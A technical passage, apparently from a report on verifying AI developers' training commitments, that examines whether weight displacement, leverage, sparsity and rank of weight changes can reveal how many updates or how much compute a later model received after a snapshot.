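The developer's claim of 500 updates for a security fix can be tested using the model from the worked example. If each update moves a weight by at most the learning rate of 10⁻⁵, 500 updates could move a typical weight by at most 0.005, a relative displacement of 0.25. A measured relative displacement of 0.5 would therefore refute the claim, provided the learning rate never exceeded 10⁻⁵. To support the claim, the relative displacement would have to be about 0.011 or less, and the verifier would have to accept that the learning rate never fell below 10⁻⁵. If the learning rate might have been as low as 10⁻⁶, a relative displacement of 0.011 would also be consistent with 50,000 updates.

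A floor on the learning rate also conflicts with good practice. *Straight to Zero* argues that lowering the learning rate linearly to zero works best for language models. Instead of a floor, the verifier could assume a known schedule, resume training from the snapshot with the developer's stated recipe, and record how the distance from the snapshot grows with the number of steps. If the later model's distance matches the curve at 500 steps, and the curve is still rising steeply there, the match is reasonable evidence for 500 updates under that recipe. But the recipe comes from the developer, and a developer that had broken its promise would have a strong incentive to misstate it.

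## Controlled runs: how far known amounts of training move the weights

Researchers have measured weight distances for many runs of known length, so we can check how well distance predicts the number of updates. In an early example, *How fine can fine-tuning be?*, Radiya-Dixit and Wang (2020) fine-tuned BERT, a 109-million-parameter language model, on eight language-understanding tasks. Because the training sets differed greatly in size, the runs ranged from 234 to 36,816 updates. The weights moved least in the shortest run and most in the longest. Across all eight, the angle between the old and new weights grew roughly as the square root of the number of updates, as it would in a random walk.

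All eight runs followed the standard BERT recipe. The result is good evidence that distance tracks updates when the recipe stays fixed, but the runs didn't test what happens when it changes.

### Dating a checkpoint from its weights alone

Other researchers have tried to tell without a reference snapshot how long a network has trained. For *An Investigation of the Weight Space to Monitor the Training Progress*, Schürholt and Borth (2020) trained 250 small convolutional networks and 250 multilayer perceptrons, a simpler kind of network, to recognize handwritten digits. They saved each network after every epoch (one pass over the training data). The networks within each group differed only in their random seed.

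A clustering algorithm first sorted the mixed-up checkpoints by distance and assigned every one to the right network. Schürholt and Borth then tried to put each network's checkpoints in order, relying on the fact that weights tend to move less per epoch as training converges. For the convolutional networks, 69 per cent of the epoch-to-epoch sequences were in the right order, or 73 per cent after they compressed the weights to 500 numbers. For the perceptrons, only 36 per cent were. On average, the method correctly ordered the first 20 epochs of a convolutional network, but only the first four or five of a perceptron. The perceptrons' weights were still moving substantially in the last epochs. Schürholt and Borth suggest that these networks either had not converged or were drifting in ways that no longer affected their behaviour.

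These networks had 1,376 and 2,160 weights. Schürholt, Kostadinov and Borth (2021) later predicted the epoch number itself. In *Hyper-Representations*, they trained a neural network to compress other networks' weights into a short summary, then fitted a linear formula to predict the epoch from that summary. They scored the predictions by R², the share of the variation in epoch numbers that the predictions account for.

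| Networks | What varied between them | R² for the epoch |
|---|---|---|
| 100 weights | Random seed only | 97% |
| 100 weights | Seed, activation function, starting distribution, learning rate | 17% |
| 4,970 weights (four image datasets) | Many training settings, but not the seed | 50–53% |

The first two rows describe networks of the same size on the same toy task. The predictor lost most of its accuracy when the training recipe varied, because the same weights could come from a short run with one recipe or a long run with another.

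The largest models in this line of work with reported epoch predictions are ResNet-18 image classifiers, which have about 12 million parameters. *Towards Scalable and Versatile Weight Space Learning* (2024) reports an R² between 0.98 and 0.999 for them on three datasets. Simple statistics of each layer's weights, such as the mean and variance, did about as well. But the predictor was trained and tested on models from the same population, and each population included 140 networks. A verifier can't ask a developer to train a hundred frontier models just to build a predictor. *Nowcasting Future Performance for Population Pruning in Survival-of-the-Fittest Training* (Städeli, Meynent and colleagues, 2026) continues this research, but it predicts a network's future accuracy and gives the predictor the epoch as an input.

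Simple weight statistics also look unpromising for estimating how long a language model has trained. *A Two-Parameter Weibull Framework for Diagnosing Transformer Weight Distributions* (2026) tracks the typical size of the weights in one part of the attention layers across the Pythia models. In the 70-million-parameter model, that size peaked near step 10,000 and then fell by 46 per cent, so the same value can occur at two points in the run. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, it was still rising when training ended.

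### Distance along public pretraining runs

For large models, the best measurements use public checkpoint series. *What a Weight Update Buys* (Shiromani, 2026) measures how far the weights of Olmo 3 7B moved over windows of 814 to about a million steps. All the windows end at step 1,413,814, the last checkpoint of the first pretraining stage, and Shiromani divides each distance by the norm of the weights at that checkpoint.

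The last column of the table below tests the simplest calibration, which treats the length of the shortest window as known, assumes the weights follow a random walk, and estimates the length of each other window from how far the weights moved during it.

| Steps in the window | Relative displacement | Steps a random walk would imply |
|---|---|---|
| 814 | 0.027 | (used for calibration) |
| 7,814 | 0.065 | 4,700 |
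| 30,814 | 0.102 | 12,000 |
| 100,814 | 0.156 | 27,000 |
| 400,814 | 0.356 | 140,000 |
| 1,000,814 | 0.918 | 940,000 |

At 100,000 steps the estimate is too low by a factor of almost four. Up to that length, the distance grows as the number of steps to the power of 0.32 to 0.42, compared with 0.5 for a random walk. For squared distance, the exponent $c$ is between about 0.64 and 0.84, mostly lower than the 0.83 to 1.1 that Kishino and colleagues found late in Pythia's training. Shiromani's own theoretical model of late training does not explain why the growth is so slow.

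The estimate for a million steps is nearly right, but only by luck. Windows longer than 400,000 steps include the early part of the run, where the learning rate was higher and the distance grew almost in proportion to the number of steps. The extra movement offsets the earlier shortfall.

These measurements undermine the assumption that $c\ge1$, which is needed for an upper bound. A verifier relying on it here would have certified that at most 27,000 steps had taken place, when the actual number was 100,000.

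This is partly because later movements tend to reverse earlier ones. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (Wang, Tang and Qi, 2026) compared the direction each Pythia weight moved between two checkpoints with its direction over the next five checkpoints. In a random walk, the two agree half the time. In the 70-million-parameter model, agreement sometimes fell below half for weights in the large matrices. Biases and normalization weights generally kept their direction better than the large matrices did, which suggests fitting a separate growth curve to each kind of weight.

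The growth slows even at a constant learning rate, although a falling rate could slow it too. OpenCoder, a language model for programming, trained at a constant learning rate $\eta$ of 3 × 10⁻⁴ after a short warm-up. *Representational drift in a code model* (2026) compares the movement of one of its layers with $\eta\sqrt{k}$, the random-walk distance for $k$ steps. Over windows of 20,000 to 30,000 steps, the layer moved 0.65 times that distance early in training and 0.30 times late. Estimating the steps from this formula would therefore recover about 42 per cent of the true number in the early windows and 9 per cent in the late ones. The norms of the layer's matrices also grew by 81 to 89 per cent over pretraining, so the same absolute movement was a smaller relative displacement later.

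A verifier measures how far the weights have moved since a snapshot, and Shiromani gives such measurements for Pythia-1.4B, starting at step 100,000. The model moved by 0.027 in the first 1,000 steps, 0.073 in the first 16,000, and 0.119 by the end of the run, 43,000 steps after the snapshot. A random walk calibrated on the first 1,000 steps underestimates the length of the full run, at about 19,000 steps. A power law fitted to the distances at 1,000 and 16,000 steps comes closer but overestimates it, at about 62,000. The falling learning rate explains much of the second error, since the last 1,000 steps of the run moved the model by only 0.012, less than half as far as the first 1,000 after the snapshot.

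### Crossing from one training stage to the next

Shiromani also measured two Olmo 3 windows that end at the finished base model, with relative displacements of 0.371 and 0.383. The shorter one starts at the end of the first pretraining stage, and the longer one starts at step 1,272,000 of that stage. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) lists checkpoints that put the second stage at about 47,600 steps and the third at 11,921. The shorter window therefore covers roughly 60,000 steps and the longer one roughly 200,000.

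So the longer window contains more than three times as many steps, but the weights moved only 3 per cent farther over it. Movements in unrelated directions combine like the two shorter sides of a right triangle, so a small movement adds little to the total distance when the other is large. Here the last two stages moved the weights so far that the 142,000 steps before them added little to the total.

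A verifier who calibrated on the first-stage curve would read a displacement of 0.371 as about 420,000 steps, seven times the true number. The new stages used different data, and a new stage often has a new learning-rate schedule too. The verifier would face the same problem if a developer took a snapshot at the end of pretraining and then started mid-training.

The two SFT stages of Olmo 3 7B moved the weights by 0.162 and 0.150. Shiromani does not report how many updates each stage took. All of the model's post-training used less than a third as many tokens as mid-training, so SFT moved the weights considerably with comparatively little data.

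### Learning rate, batch size, schedule and data

To see what each setting contributes, Shiromani trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, with either SFT or DPO at three constant learning rates. Every run used the same collection of rated answers and processed eight examples per update. The runs also kept a high-precision copy of the weights; without one, rounding can erase small updates. The table gives the relative displacement of the weights.

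| Training | Learning rate | After 50 updates | After 600 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.00024 | 0.0013 | – |
| SFT | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.0014 | 0.0060 | 0.017 |
| SFT | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.012 | 0.037 | – |
| DPO | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.000094 | 0.00032 | – |
| DPO | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.00091 | 0.0029 | 0.011 |
| DPO | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0091 | 0.030 | – |

The learning rate has the largest effect on how far the weights move. SFT moved the model slightly further in 50 updates at the middle rate than in 600 at the lowest. Over 600 updates, a tenfold higher rate moved the model nine to ten times as far with DPO and about five or six times as far with SFT. From 50 to 600 updates, the SFT distance grew roughly as a power of the number of updates, with an exponent of about 0.68 at the lowest rate, 0.59 at the middle one and 0.45 at the highest. Kunin and colleagues also found lower exponents at higher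 learning rates in image classifiers.

Extrapolating these curves suggests that the model would need about 13,000 updates at the highest rate to reach 0.15, the displacement that Olmo's SFT reached. At the middle rate, it would need about 3.6 million if the trend between 600 and 10,000 updates continued. Neither number is a sound estimate for Olmo, which is a different model with different data, but a verifier who knew only the displacement could not choose between them.

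The two long runs also test extrapolation with an exactly known recipe. Suppose a verifier had measured the DPO run at 50 and 600 updates, fitted a power law and then received the final model. Its distance of 0.011 would imply about 10,500 updates, an error of 5 per cent. The same procedure for SFT gives about 3,500 updates instead of 10,000, because the distance grew more slowly after the first 600. The recipe stayed the same throughout each run, so extrapolating from a short calibration run can fail even when the recipe is correct. The verifier should run the recipe for the full length that the developer claims.

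Batch size has little effect on how far each update moves the weights. In one comparison, Shiromani trained OLMo 2 1B with DPO at a constant learning rate of 2.5 × 10⁻⁶. With 128 pairs of answers per update, 600 updates moved the model by 0.00069. With eight pairs, 800 updates moved it by 0.00076, or about 0.00066 when scaled to 600 updates by the square-root rule. The two distances are nearly equal, although the larger batches contained 16 times as much data. This is plausible because Adam divides out the size of the gradient.

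Distance can therefore give a badly wrong estimate of compute, even where it recovers the number of updates well. For texts of equal length, the run with large batches used about 16 times as many FLOP per update. A verifier who assumed small batches would underestimate the training compute by the same factor.

The learning-rate schedule shifts the curve roughly as the theory predicts, at least for DPO. With a linear decay to zero, a random walk should cover $1/\sqrt3$, or 58 per cent, of the distance it covers at a constant rate. In Shiromani's 600-update DPO runs on Qwen, the runs with linear decay moved 57 to 59 per cent as far as those at a constant rate. For SFT at the middle learning rate, the figure was 77 per cent. The later updates in the constant-rate SFT run added less distance than predicted, probably because more of them cancelled out.

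Changing the data within one kind of training mattered little. Shiromani replaced the collection of rated answers with the Allen Institute's preference data for OLMo 2, and the displacement after 600 DPO updates stayed the same to two digits, both for Qwen and for OLMo 2 1B. What the model has already learned can matter more. In *TLDChoiceNet*, Ning and Braza (2026) trained a small image classifier on various datasets and then fine-tuned it to recognize plant leaves. Its weights moved less during fine-tuning if it had first trained on plant diseases rather than birds. They tested only one small network, but the result fits what happened in Olmo's later stages. It means a verifier should not calibrate on generic text if the developer's fine-tuning data were unusual.

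How far the weights move also depends on the starting model. With the same DPO recipe and 600 updates, Qwen2.5-0.5B moved by 0.0030 and OLMo 2 1B by 0.0014. Model size alone doesn't explain this difference. When Shiromani repeated the SFT runs on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model at the two lower learning rates, it moved as far in 600 updates as the 0.5B model had, by 0.0013 and 0.0060. A verifier who holds the snapshot can remove this source of error by starting the calibration runs from it.

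### Re-running a released recipe

Shiromani then tested the calibration in the best possible case, where the starting weights and the recipe are both public. The Allen Institute has released OLMo 2 1B from before and after its DPO stage, along with the preference data and training instructions. The stage is one pass over 378,301 pairs of answers in batches of 128, or 2,955 updates (slightly more than the 2,905 that Banaei and colleagues list). The learning rate rises to 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ over the first tenth of the run and then falls linearly to zero, and there is no weight decay. Shiromani ran this recipe twice from the released SFT checkpoint, shuffling the data differently each time.

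| Model | Relative displacement from the SFT checkpoint |
|---|---|
| Released DPO model | 0.0008520 |
| First re-run | 0.0008594 |
| Second re-run | 0.0008547 |

The re-runs moved the weights by distances within 0.9 and 0.3 per cent of the released model's. Most of the randomness in training evidently averages out over a billion weights, so the order of the data makes almost no difference to how far the weights move. Each run took 8.6 hours on two H100 chips, so the check takes little compute for a model of this size.

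If the developer had run the same recipe for more or fewer updates, with the schedule scaled to fit, the distance would have changed about as the square root of the number of updates. An error of 1 per cent in the matched distance therefore means an error of about 2 per cent in the estimated number of updates, or about 60 of the 2,955.

The match is much weaker evidence about whether the developer finished the run. Near the end, the learning rate is so low that the weights hardly move. Under the random-walk rule, the last quarter of the run (about 740 updates) adds only about 1 per cent to the distance. The rule seems to fit this run well. It predicts that the model covers 32 per cent of the final distance by the end of the warm-up, and the re-runs covered about 34 per cent. A developer who stopped after 2,200 updates would therefore have come about as close to the released distance as the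 re-runs did. Hundreds of extra updates at the very end of a decayed schedule could also go unnoticed.

All of this depends on knowing the recipe. Shiromani also trained from the same SFT checkpoint with a plain recipe that a verifier might reasonably guess, using a constant rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, eight pairs per update and the standard DPO loss. That run moved the model by 0.0014 in 600 updates. By the square-root rule, it would have reached the released model's displacement after about 220 updates, using fewer than 1,800 pairs. The true run took 13 times as many updates and used more than 200 times as many pairs. A verifier who guessed the plain recipe would therefore badly underestimate the compute, even with the right starting weights, the right kind of training and a learning rate within a factor of two of the true peak.

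A company under suspicion usually publishes neither its fine-tuning data nor its settings. Even with the Allen Institute's documentation, Shiromani had to assume that the original run did not clip large gradients. If the company disclosed a recipe in confidence, a false recipe could still match the measured distance. In the DPO runs, distance was nearly proportional to the learning rate and grew roughly with the square root of the number of updates, so halving the rate and quadrupling the updates gives about the same distance.

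Measuring something besides distance can expose some false recipes. Shiromani measured how strongly each weight change altered the model's outputs, relative to a random change of the same size. The re-runs came within 4 per cent of the released model on this measure, while the plain recipe scored five to six times lower, despite moving the weights nearly the same distance. A company that falsely claimed to have used the plain recipe would fail this test even if it chose the number of updates to make the distance match.

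## Reinforcement learning: much compute, little movement

The calibration runs so far used pretraining, SFT and DPO. RL moves the weights much less for the same compute. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports that the RL stage of Olmo 3 7B Think, a model that writes out long working before it answers, took 9,760 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour). The last two stages of pretraining, mid-training and long-context training, took 9,629 GPU-hours together. By Shiromani's measurements, those two stages moved the weights by 0.371 and the RL stage moved them by 0.0008, about 460 times less.

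RL typically moves a model much less than SFT does. Most of the released RL stages that Shiromani measured have a relative displacement between 0.0005 and 0.0015, and the DPO stages fall in about the same range. The largest RL displacement was 0.0032, for ProRL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that NVIDIA trained with RL for more than 3,000 steps. SFT moved Olmo 3 by about 0.15, and two other open models by 0.026 and 0.039.

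### Where the compute goes

As in the customer-service run described earlier, generating attempts took most of the RL compute for Olmo 3 Think. An attempt averaged more than 10,000 tokens and could reach 32,768. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), the model's technical report, describes a representative run in which each step took 1,000 seconds and the chips that update the weights worked for only 125 of them. At that pace, the 15-day RL run for the 7B Think model would have had about 1,300 steps. The SFT stage before it made about 45,000 updates in a quarter of the GPU-hours.

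Only some other developers report similar proportions. *CantoneseLLM v2*, a 2026 report on reasoning in Cantonese, lists 1,697 GPU-hours for the main RL stage and 327 for continued pretraining, SFT and preference training combined. Generation took up 81 to 87 per cent of each RL step. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) instead reports 763 GPU-hours for a 40-step RL run and about 17,205 for SFT. A verifier who knows only that a later model went through RL therefore can't assume that RL used most of the training compute.

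An RL stage can also continue after a release. Ettinger and colleagues describe how the Allen Institute released Olmo 3 Think 32B, then continued its best RL run for 21 more days on 224 GPUs to make Olmo 3.1. The extra training took about 113,000 GPU-hours, nearly half as many as pretraining the 7B model.

Preference training also uses compute that doesn't change the model's weights, because the pairs of answers have to be generated first. The DPO runs take little compute, at 286 GPU-hours for the 7B Think model. For Olmo 3 Think, two other models wrote the pairs, a strong one for the chosen answers and a weak one for the rejected ones. Morrison and colleagues estimate that generating synthetic data for the whole Olmo 3 family took about 4.9 million GPU-hours, on slower chips than the training runs used. Before RL, the 7B model also wrote eight answers to every candidate prompt so that the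 developers could discard the easy prompts, and this filtering didn't change its weights either.

The released weights also don't reflect discarded runs. The Allen Institute used only 8 per cent of its RL GPU-hours for Olmo 3 on final runs, and the rest on experiments, failed runs and tuning. If a promise to stop training also covers experiments, the distance between the snapshot and the later model can reflect only a small part of what the promise forbids.

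### Does distance rank the stages by compute?

The Olmo 3 technical report gives mostly running times and chip counts, but Morrison and colleagues list GPU-hours for each stage. The table shows these GPU-hours alongside Shiromani's displacements for the 7B model.

| Stage | GPU-hours | Relative displacement | GPU-hours per 0.001 of displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-training and long-context training | 9,629 | 0.371 | 26 |
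| Think SFT | 2,409 | 0.150 | 16 |
| Think DPO | 286 | 0.00038 | 750 |
| Think RL | 9,760 | 0.00081 | 12,100 |
| Instruct DPO | 225 | 0.00088 | 250 |
| Instruct RL | 3,777 | 0.00108 | 3,500 |

The table leaves out Instruct SFT, which took 167 GPU-hours. That stage starts from the Think SFT model, but Shiromani measured its displacement from the base model, so the figure of 0.162 includes both SFT stages.

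Ranking the stages by distance predicts their order in GPU-hours little better than guessing. It orders nine of the table's 15 pairs correctly, and guessing would average seven or eight. Think RL took the most GPU-hours but ranks fifth of six by distance. A verifier who calibrated on SFT, at 16 GPU-hours per 0.001 of displacement, would estimate 13 GPU-hours for Think RL.

The split of RL hours between generation and training is uncertain. Morrison and colleagues list equal hours for each in the 7B Think run, but Ettinger and colleagues describe seven machines generating for every two training. If the second ratio applied to the released run, RL would have used even more compute than the table shows.

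However, RL does fewer FLOP per GPU-hour than the other training stages, because the chips that update the weights sit idle about three quarters of the time and generating text one token at a time leaves much of a chip's arithmetic capacity unused. The RL run trained on about 8.7 billion tokens, without a reference model. At $8N$ FLOP per token, that is about 4.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP, plus the FLOP used to generate attempts that the run discarded. Mid-training and long-context training processed 150 billion tokens, or 6.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and Think SFT processed 45 billion, or 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP.

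The RL stage therefore probably used fewer FLOP than the SFT stage, and ranking these three stages by distance gives the same order as ranking them by FLOP. Distance still badly misjudges their relative compute, because RL used at least 36 times as many FLOP per unit of distance as mid-training did and 48 times as many as SFT. Distance can also rank stages in the wrong order by FLOP, since Think RL trained on almost 13 times as many tokens as Instruct RL but moved the weights only three quarters as far.

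### Why the weights move so little

At equal settings, an RL run moves the weights about as far as a DPO run and perhaps half as far as an SFT run, so RL updates are not inherently small. Shiromani trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with RL on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, at three constant learning rates. After 25 updates, the weights had moved by 0.00013, 0.0004 and 0.0013. Dividing each distance by its learning rate and by the square root of the number of updates gives 26 or 27 in all three cases. The same calculation gives about 26 for DPO on that model after 50 updates, at all three of its learning rates, and between 34 and 68 for SFT.

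The released RL and DPO stages changed the weights so little mainly because their developers chose low learning rates and, in RL, had enough compute for only a small number of updates. Olmo 3's Think SFT used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, more than 600 times the 8 × 10⁻⁸ used in its Think DPO. OLMo 2 1B's RL stages used 5 × 10⁻⁷ (see the earlier table of its settings).

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) offers an information-based explanation of why such small movement is enough to improve a model. When the model makes $k$ attempts at a problem and a program marks each one right or wrong, the marks carry at most $k$ bits. The text of the attempts adds nothing useful by itself, because the model wrote it. In SFT, by contrast, nothing indicates which features of an example answer matter for the task, so the model has to absorb all of them. In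 the paper's GSM8K runs, 7,500 problems with four attempts each and three passes over the data give at most 90,000 bits of reward, or about 11 kilobytes.

If RL gives a model so little information to store, a very small change to the model should be able to hold it. To test this, Morris and colleagues froze all the weights of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and trained only a change added to its matrices, which they built from fixed matrices and a handful of trainable numbers. The model's matrices can share these numbers, so there can be as few as one. For each count of trainable numbers, they chose the best of seven learning rates, averaging over three random seeds. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K.

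| Trained parameters | RL | SFT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

Thirteen parameters take up 26 bytes, but fixed matrices spread their effect over many of the model's weights, not just 13. SFT worked best with at least a million trained parameters.

The rise from 76 to 91 per cent probably overstates how much the model learned. Another table in the same paper uses a different team's baseline, which has the untrained model at 88.2 per cent on GSM8K, so some of the gain may come from learning the expected answer format. The result does hold on harder material, though. After RL on difficult competition problems, the 13-parameter version averaged 50.1 per cent over six math benchmarks, compared with 40.3 for the untrained model and 55.2 after full training. Morris and colleagues also suggest that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining, in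 which case RL mostly brought out abilities it already had.

Training so few parameters saves little compute, because the model still has to write every attempt and pass it through the whole network again for training. Two runs can therefore use about the same compute and improve the model by similar amounts, even if one adjusts 13 numbers and the other 7.6 billion. However small the weight change is, a verifier cannot use it to rule out a large and useful RL run.

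### Weights that appear untouched

A verifier could count how many weights changed instead of measuring how far they moved. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) did this for released models in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, treating preference methods such as DPO as RL. Between 68.5 and 96 per cent of the weights stayed the same through RL, but only 6 to 15 per cent did through SFT. Even in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had more than 8,000 steps of large-scale RL, 86 per cent of the weights were unchanged.

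The changes were spread over nearly all layers. In one RL run, 72 per cent of the weights never received an update, 8 per cent received updates that cancelled out, and 20 per cent ended up changed. When Mukherjee and colleagues repeated the training and updated only the weights that had changed the first time, they got almost the same model. They attribute the pattern mainly to training on text close to what the model would already write, which requires less change.

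Much of this apparent lack of movement comes from how developers store weights. The usual format, bf16, uses 16 bits per number, only seven of which hold the binary digits after the leading 1. Near 0.02, neighbouring bf16 values are about 0.00012 apart, so a change of less than 0.00006 rounds back to the old value. At a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, a weight of that size needs about 120 full steps in one direction before the stored number changes. If the steps form a random walk, it needs about 15,000 steps.

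The effect of rounding depends on when it happens. In standard mixed-precision training, the optimizer keeps a copy of the weights in 32-bit format (fp32), where small changes accumulate, although the released bf16 file may not show them. In Shiromani's re-runs of the OLMo 2 1B recipe, for example, which kept an fp32 copy, 47.8 and 47.9 per cent of the final weights were identical to the starting model's after rounding to bf16. The share in the Allen Institute's released model is 47.9 per cent.

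Some training programs instead apply updates directly to bf16 weights, where rounding erases small updates as they occur. Shiromani compared the two methods on Qwen2.5-0.5B with the same data, learning rates and 600 updates. At a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, direct bf16 training left 99 per cent of the weights unchanged, and the DPO run moved the model only a fourteenth as far as it did with an fp32 copy. A verifier who assumed the wrong method and estimated the number of updates from that distance, treating training as a random walk, would be wrong by a factor of about 190. The smallest weights still moved, because bf16 values lie much closer together near zero, so a hash of the weights would have changed.

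SFT in that setting also left 99 per cent of the weights unchanged. A high share of unchanged weights is not a reliable sign of RL, because a low learning rate can produce it with either SFT or RL.

The share of weights counted as unchanged also depends on the test used. Mukherjee and colleagues treated two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001, which misses real changes in weights with magnitudes below about 0.002. For the DPO stage of Tülu 3 8B, another open model, 81.4 per cent of the weights counted as unchanged under their method, compared with 76 per cent under Shiromani's, which required exact equality. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, used a test that matches the spacing of bf16 values and found 36 to 92 per cent unchanged after RL, compared with 0.6 to 18.8 per cent after SFT.

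Zhu and colleagues argue that rounding alone cannot explain why the weight changes from RL look so sparse. They point out that a widely used RL program keeps its optimizer state in fp32. They also found that five RL runs from one starting model, with different data and algorithms, tended to change the same weights. In one layer, the overlap between two runs averaged about 0.58, compared with about 0.43 expected if the runs were independent. They propose that RL keeps each step close to the model's current behaviour, that the structure of the pretrained weights then steers updates away from the directions that dominate each matrix, and that rounding hides the small updates that land elsewhere. The overlap disappeared when they rotated the weights in a way that preserved the model's function, which supports their claim that the structure of the weights steers the updates.

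But when they raised the learning rate, most of the sparsity disappeared too. Together with Shiromani's runs, this suggests that rounding keeps the weights unchanged and the bias of RL determines which ones. It is also evidence against the idea that RL gives most weights no gradient.

The share of weights that change grows during a run, so it could serve as a rough gauge of the amount of training when everything else stays the same. Among RL models that started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, the two versions of ProRL, which were trained for unusually long, kept 36 and 38 per cent of their weights unchanged, while three others kept 46 to 54 per cent. The comparison is not reliable across different starting models, since DeepSeek-R1-Zero kept 86 per cent of its weights unchanged.

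Rounding also affects the lower bound on updates, which depends on the largest changes in single weights. A true change of just over 0.00006 in a weight near 0.02 appears in the file as 0.00012, about twice its size. Before applying the bound, a verifier should subtract half the spacing between neighbouring bf16 values from each measured change. If the developer resumed from an fp32 copy instead of the stored bf16 snapshot, the snapshot contains rounding error too, and the verifier should subtract a full spacing. For many RL stages, this correction would leave little of the measured change.

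### Leverage as an alternative gauge

One reply to all this is that a verifier should measure how much the model's behaviour changed, since a small change to the weights can have large effects. Shiromani's measure from the re-run test, which compares a weight delta's effect on the predictions with that of a random delta of the same size, does something close to this. Its name is leverage, and for small changes it equals

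$$\rho=\frac{\Delta^{\top}F\,\Delta\,/\,\|\Delta\|^2}{\operatorname{tr}(F)/d},$$

where $\Delta$ is the weight delta, $d$ the number of weights, and $F$ the Fisher matrix, which describes how strongly the predictions react to movement in each direction. The numerator is the sensitivity along the path that training took, and the denominator is the average sensitivity over all directions.

| Kind of training | Leverage |
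|---|---|
| Late pretraining, including mid-training | 0.8–0.95 |
| SFT | 5.4–5.7 |
| RL | about 400–1,500 |
| DPO | about 400–23,000 |

The change in predictions grows with the square of the distance the weights move, so an RL stage with a leverage of 400 changes the predictions as much as a random weight change 20 times as large would. Late pretraining affected the predictions no more than a random weight change of the same size would.

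Leverage identifies the kind of training well, and it can help a verifier recognize that a small displacement came from RL or DPO. It is a poor measure of the amount of training. The most direct attempt to measure the amount with it is to multiply leverage by the squared displacement, which gives the total change in predictions up to a factor that depends on the starting model.

| Stage of Olmo 3 7B | GPU-hours | Leverage | Leverage × displacement² |
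|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-training and long-context training | 9,629 | 0.78 | 0.11 |
| Think SFT | 2,409 | 5.4 | 0.12 |
| Think DPO | 286 | 3,304 | 0.00048 |
| Think RL | 9,760 | 410 | 0.00027 |
| Instruct DPO | 225 | 6,165 | 0.0048 |
| Instruct RL | 3,777 | 665 | 0.00078 |

By this estimate, the stage with the most GPU-hours changed the model's predictions the least. Think RL took 34 times as many GPU-hours as Think DPO and changed the predictions about half as much. The estimate puts only six of the 15 pairs in the right order, fewer than distance does. The first two rows are rough because the formula holds only for small changes, and these stages moved the weights a long way. But swapping the two rows would add only one correct pair.

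Treating low leverage as a sign of more training looks more promising. In 12 of the 15 pairs, the stage with the lower leverage took more GPU-hours. Leverage also falls during many runs. In Shiromani's SFT run on Qwen at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, it dropped from 59 after 50 updates to 8 after 600 and 3.5 after 10,000. A verifier could try to estimate the length of a run from how far leverage has fallen.

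The learning rate also makes this method unreliable. At 5 × 10⁻⁷, the same SFT run still had a leverage of 35 after 600 updates, while the faster run passed that value after roughly 100. Precision affects leverage too. At equal distance, SFT directly on bf16 weights had a leverage of about 7, compared with about 32 for SFT with an fp32 copy. With the loss function from the OLMo 2 recipe and otherwise plain settings, leverage did not fall at all. Leverage also depends on the test text. For an Olmo 3 model trained with RL on math, it was 4,356 on math problems and 235 on Wikipedia text.

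In RL, where a better gauge would help most, leverage barely changes with the length of training. The Allen Institute released 13 checkpoints from the RL stage of OLMo 2 1B, from step 200 to step 2,600, and leverage stayed between 480 and 620 across them. Shiromani's short RL runs showed no steady decline either. Because leverage is nearly constant, the estimated change in predictions is roughly proportional to the squared distance, so it gives the verifier no information about the length of an RL run beyond what the distance already provides.

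## Whether the rank of the weight change reveals the amount of training

Distance and leverage each reduce the weight delta to one number. Neither shows how many directions training moved a weight matrix in, which can range from a few to thousands. If new data keep adding directions, a verifier might be able to estimate how much data the model saw by counting them. This works under the simplest kind of training, but only for the first few thousand tokens.

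### Singular values and rank

Any matrix is a sum of simple pieces, each of them a column of numbers multiplied by a row. For example,

$$\begin{pmatrix}2.1&1.9\\0.8&1.2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix}+0.1\begin{pmatrix}1\\-2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

In a singular value decomposition, the columns of different pieces are at right angles, and so are the rows, as they are here. The size of each piece is its singular value, and the two here are 3.16 and 0.316.

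The rank is the number of nonzero singular values, so this matrix has rank two. Rank counts both pieces equally, even though the second is only a tenth the size of the first. Stable rank accounts for size by dividing the sum of the squared singular values (the squared Frobenius norm) by the largest squared singular value. Here that gives 10.1/10, or 1.01, so by this measure the matrix has barely more than one direction.

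### What each token adds

A linear layer multiplies an input vector $x$ by a weight matrix $W$. When the model trains on one token, the gradient for $W$ is $\delta x^\top$, where $\delta$ holds the gradient of the error with respect to each of the layer's outputs. This is a column times a row, so it has rank one. The gradient for $n$ tokens is a sum of $n$ such terms and has rank at most $n$, as *Backward Lens* (2024) proves. Plain gradient descent only adds up gradients, so for a matrix with $m$ rows and $n$ columns,

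$$\operatorname{rank}(\Delta W)\le\min(m,\;n,\;\text{number of tokens seen}).$$

In principle, the rank of the weight change gives a lower bound on the amount of training, since a change of rank 500 requires at least 500 tokens. But a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix cannot have a rank above 4,096, so the bound stops rising there. *DAGER* (2024), a method for reconstructing text from gradients, relies on batches with fewer tokens than the width of the matrix. One update in OLMo's mid-training used 2.1 million tokens, 512 times the minimum needed for such a matrix to reach full rank.

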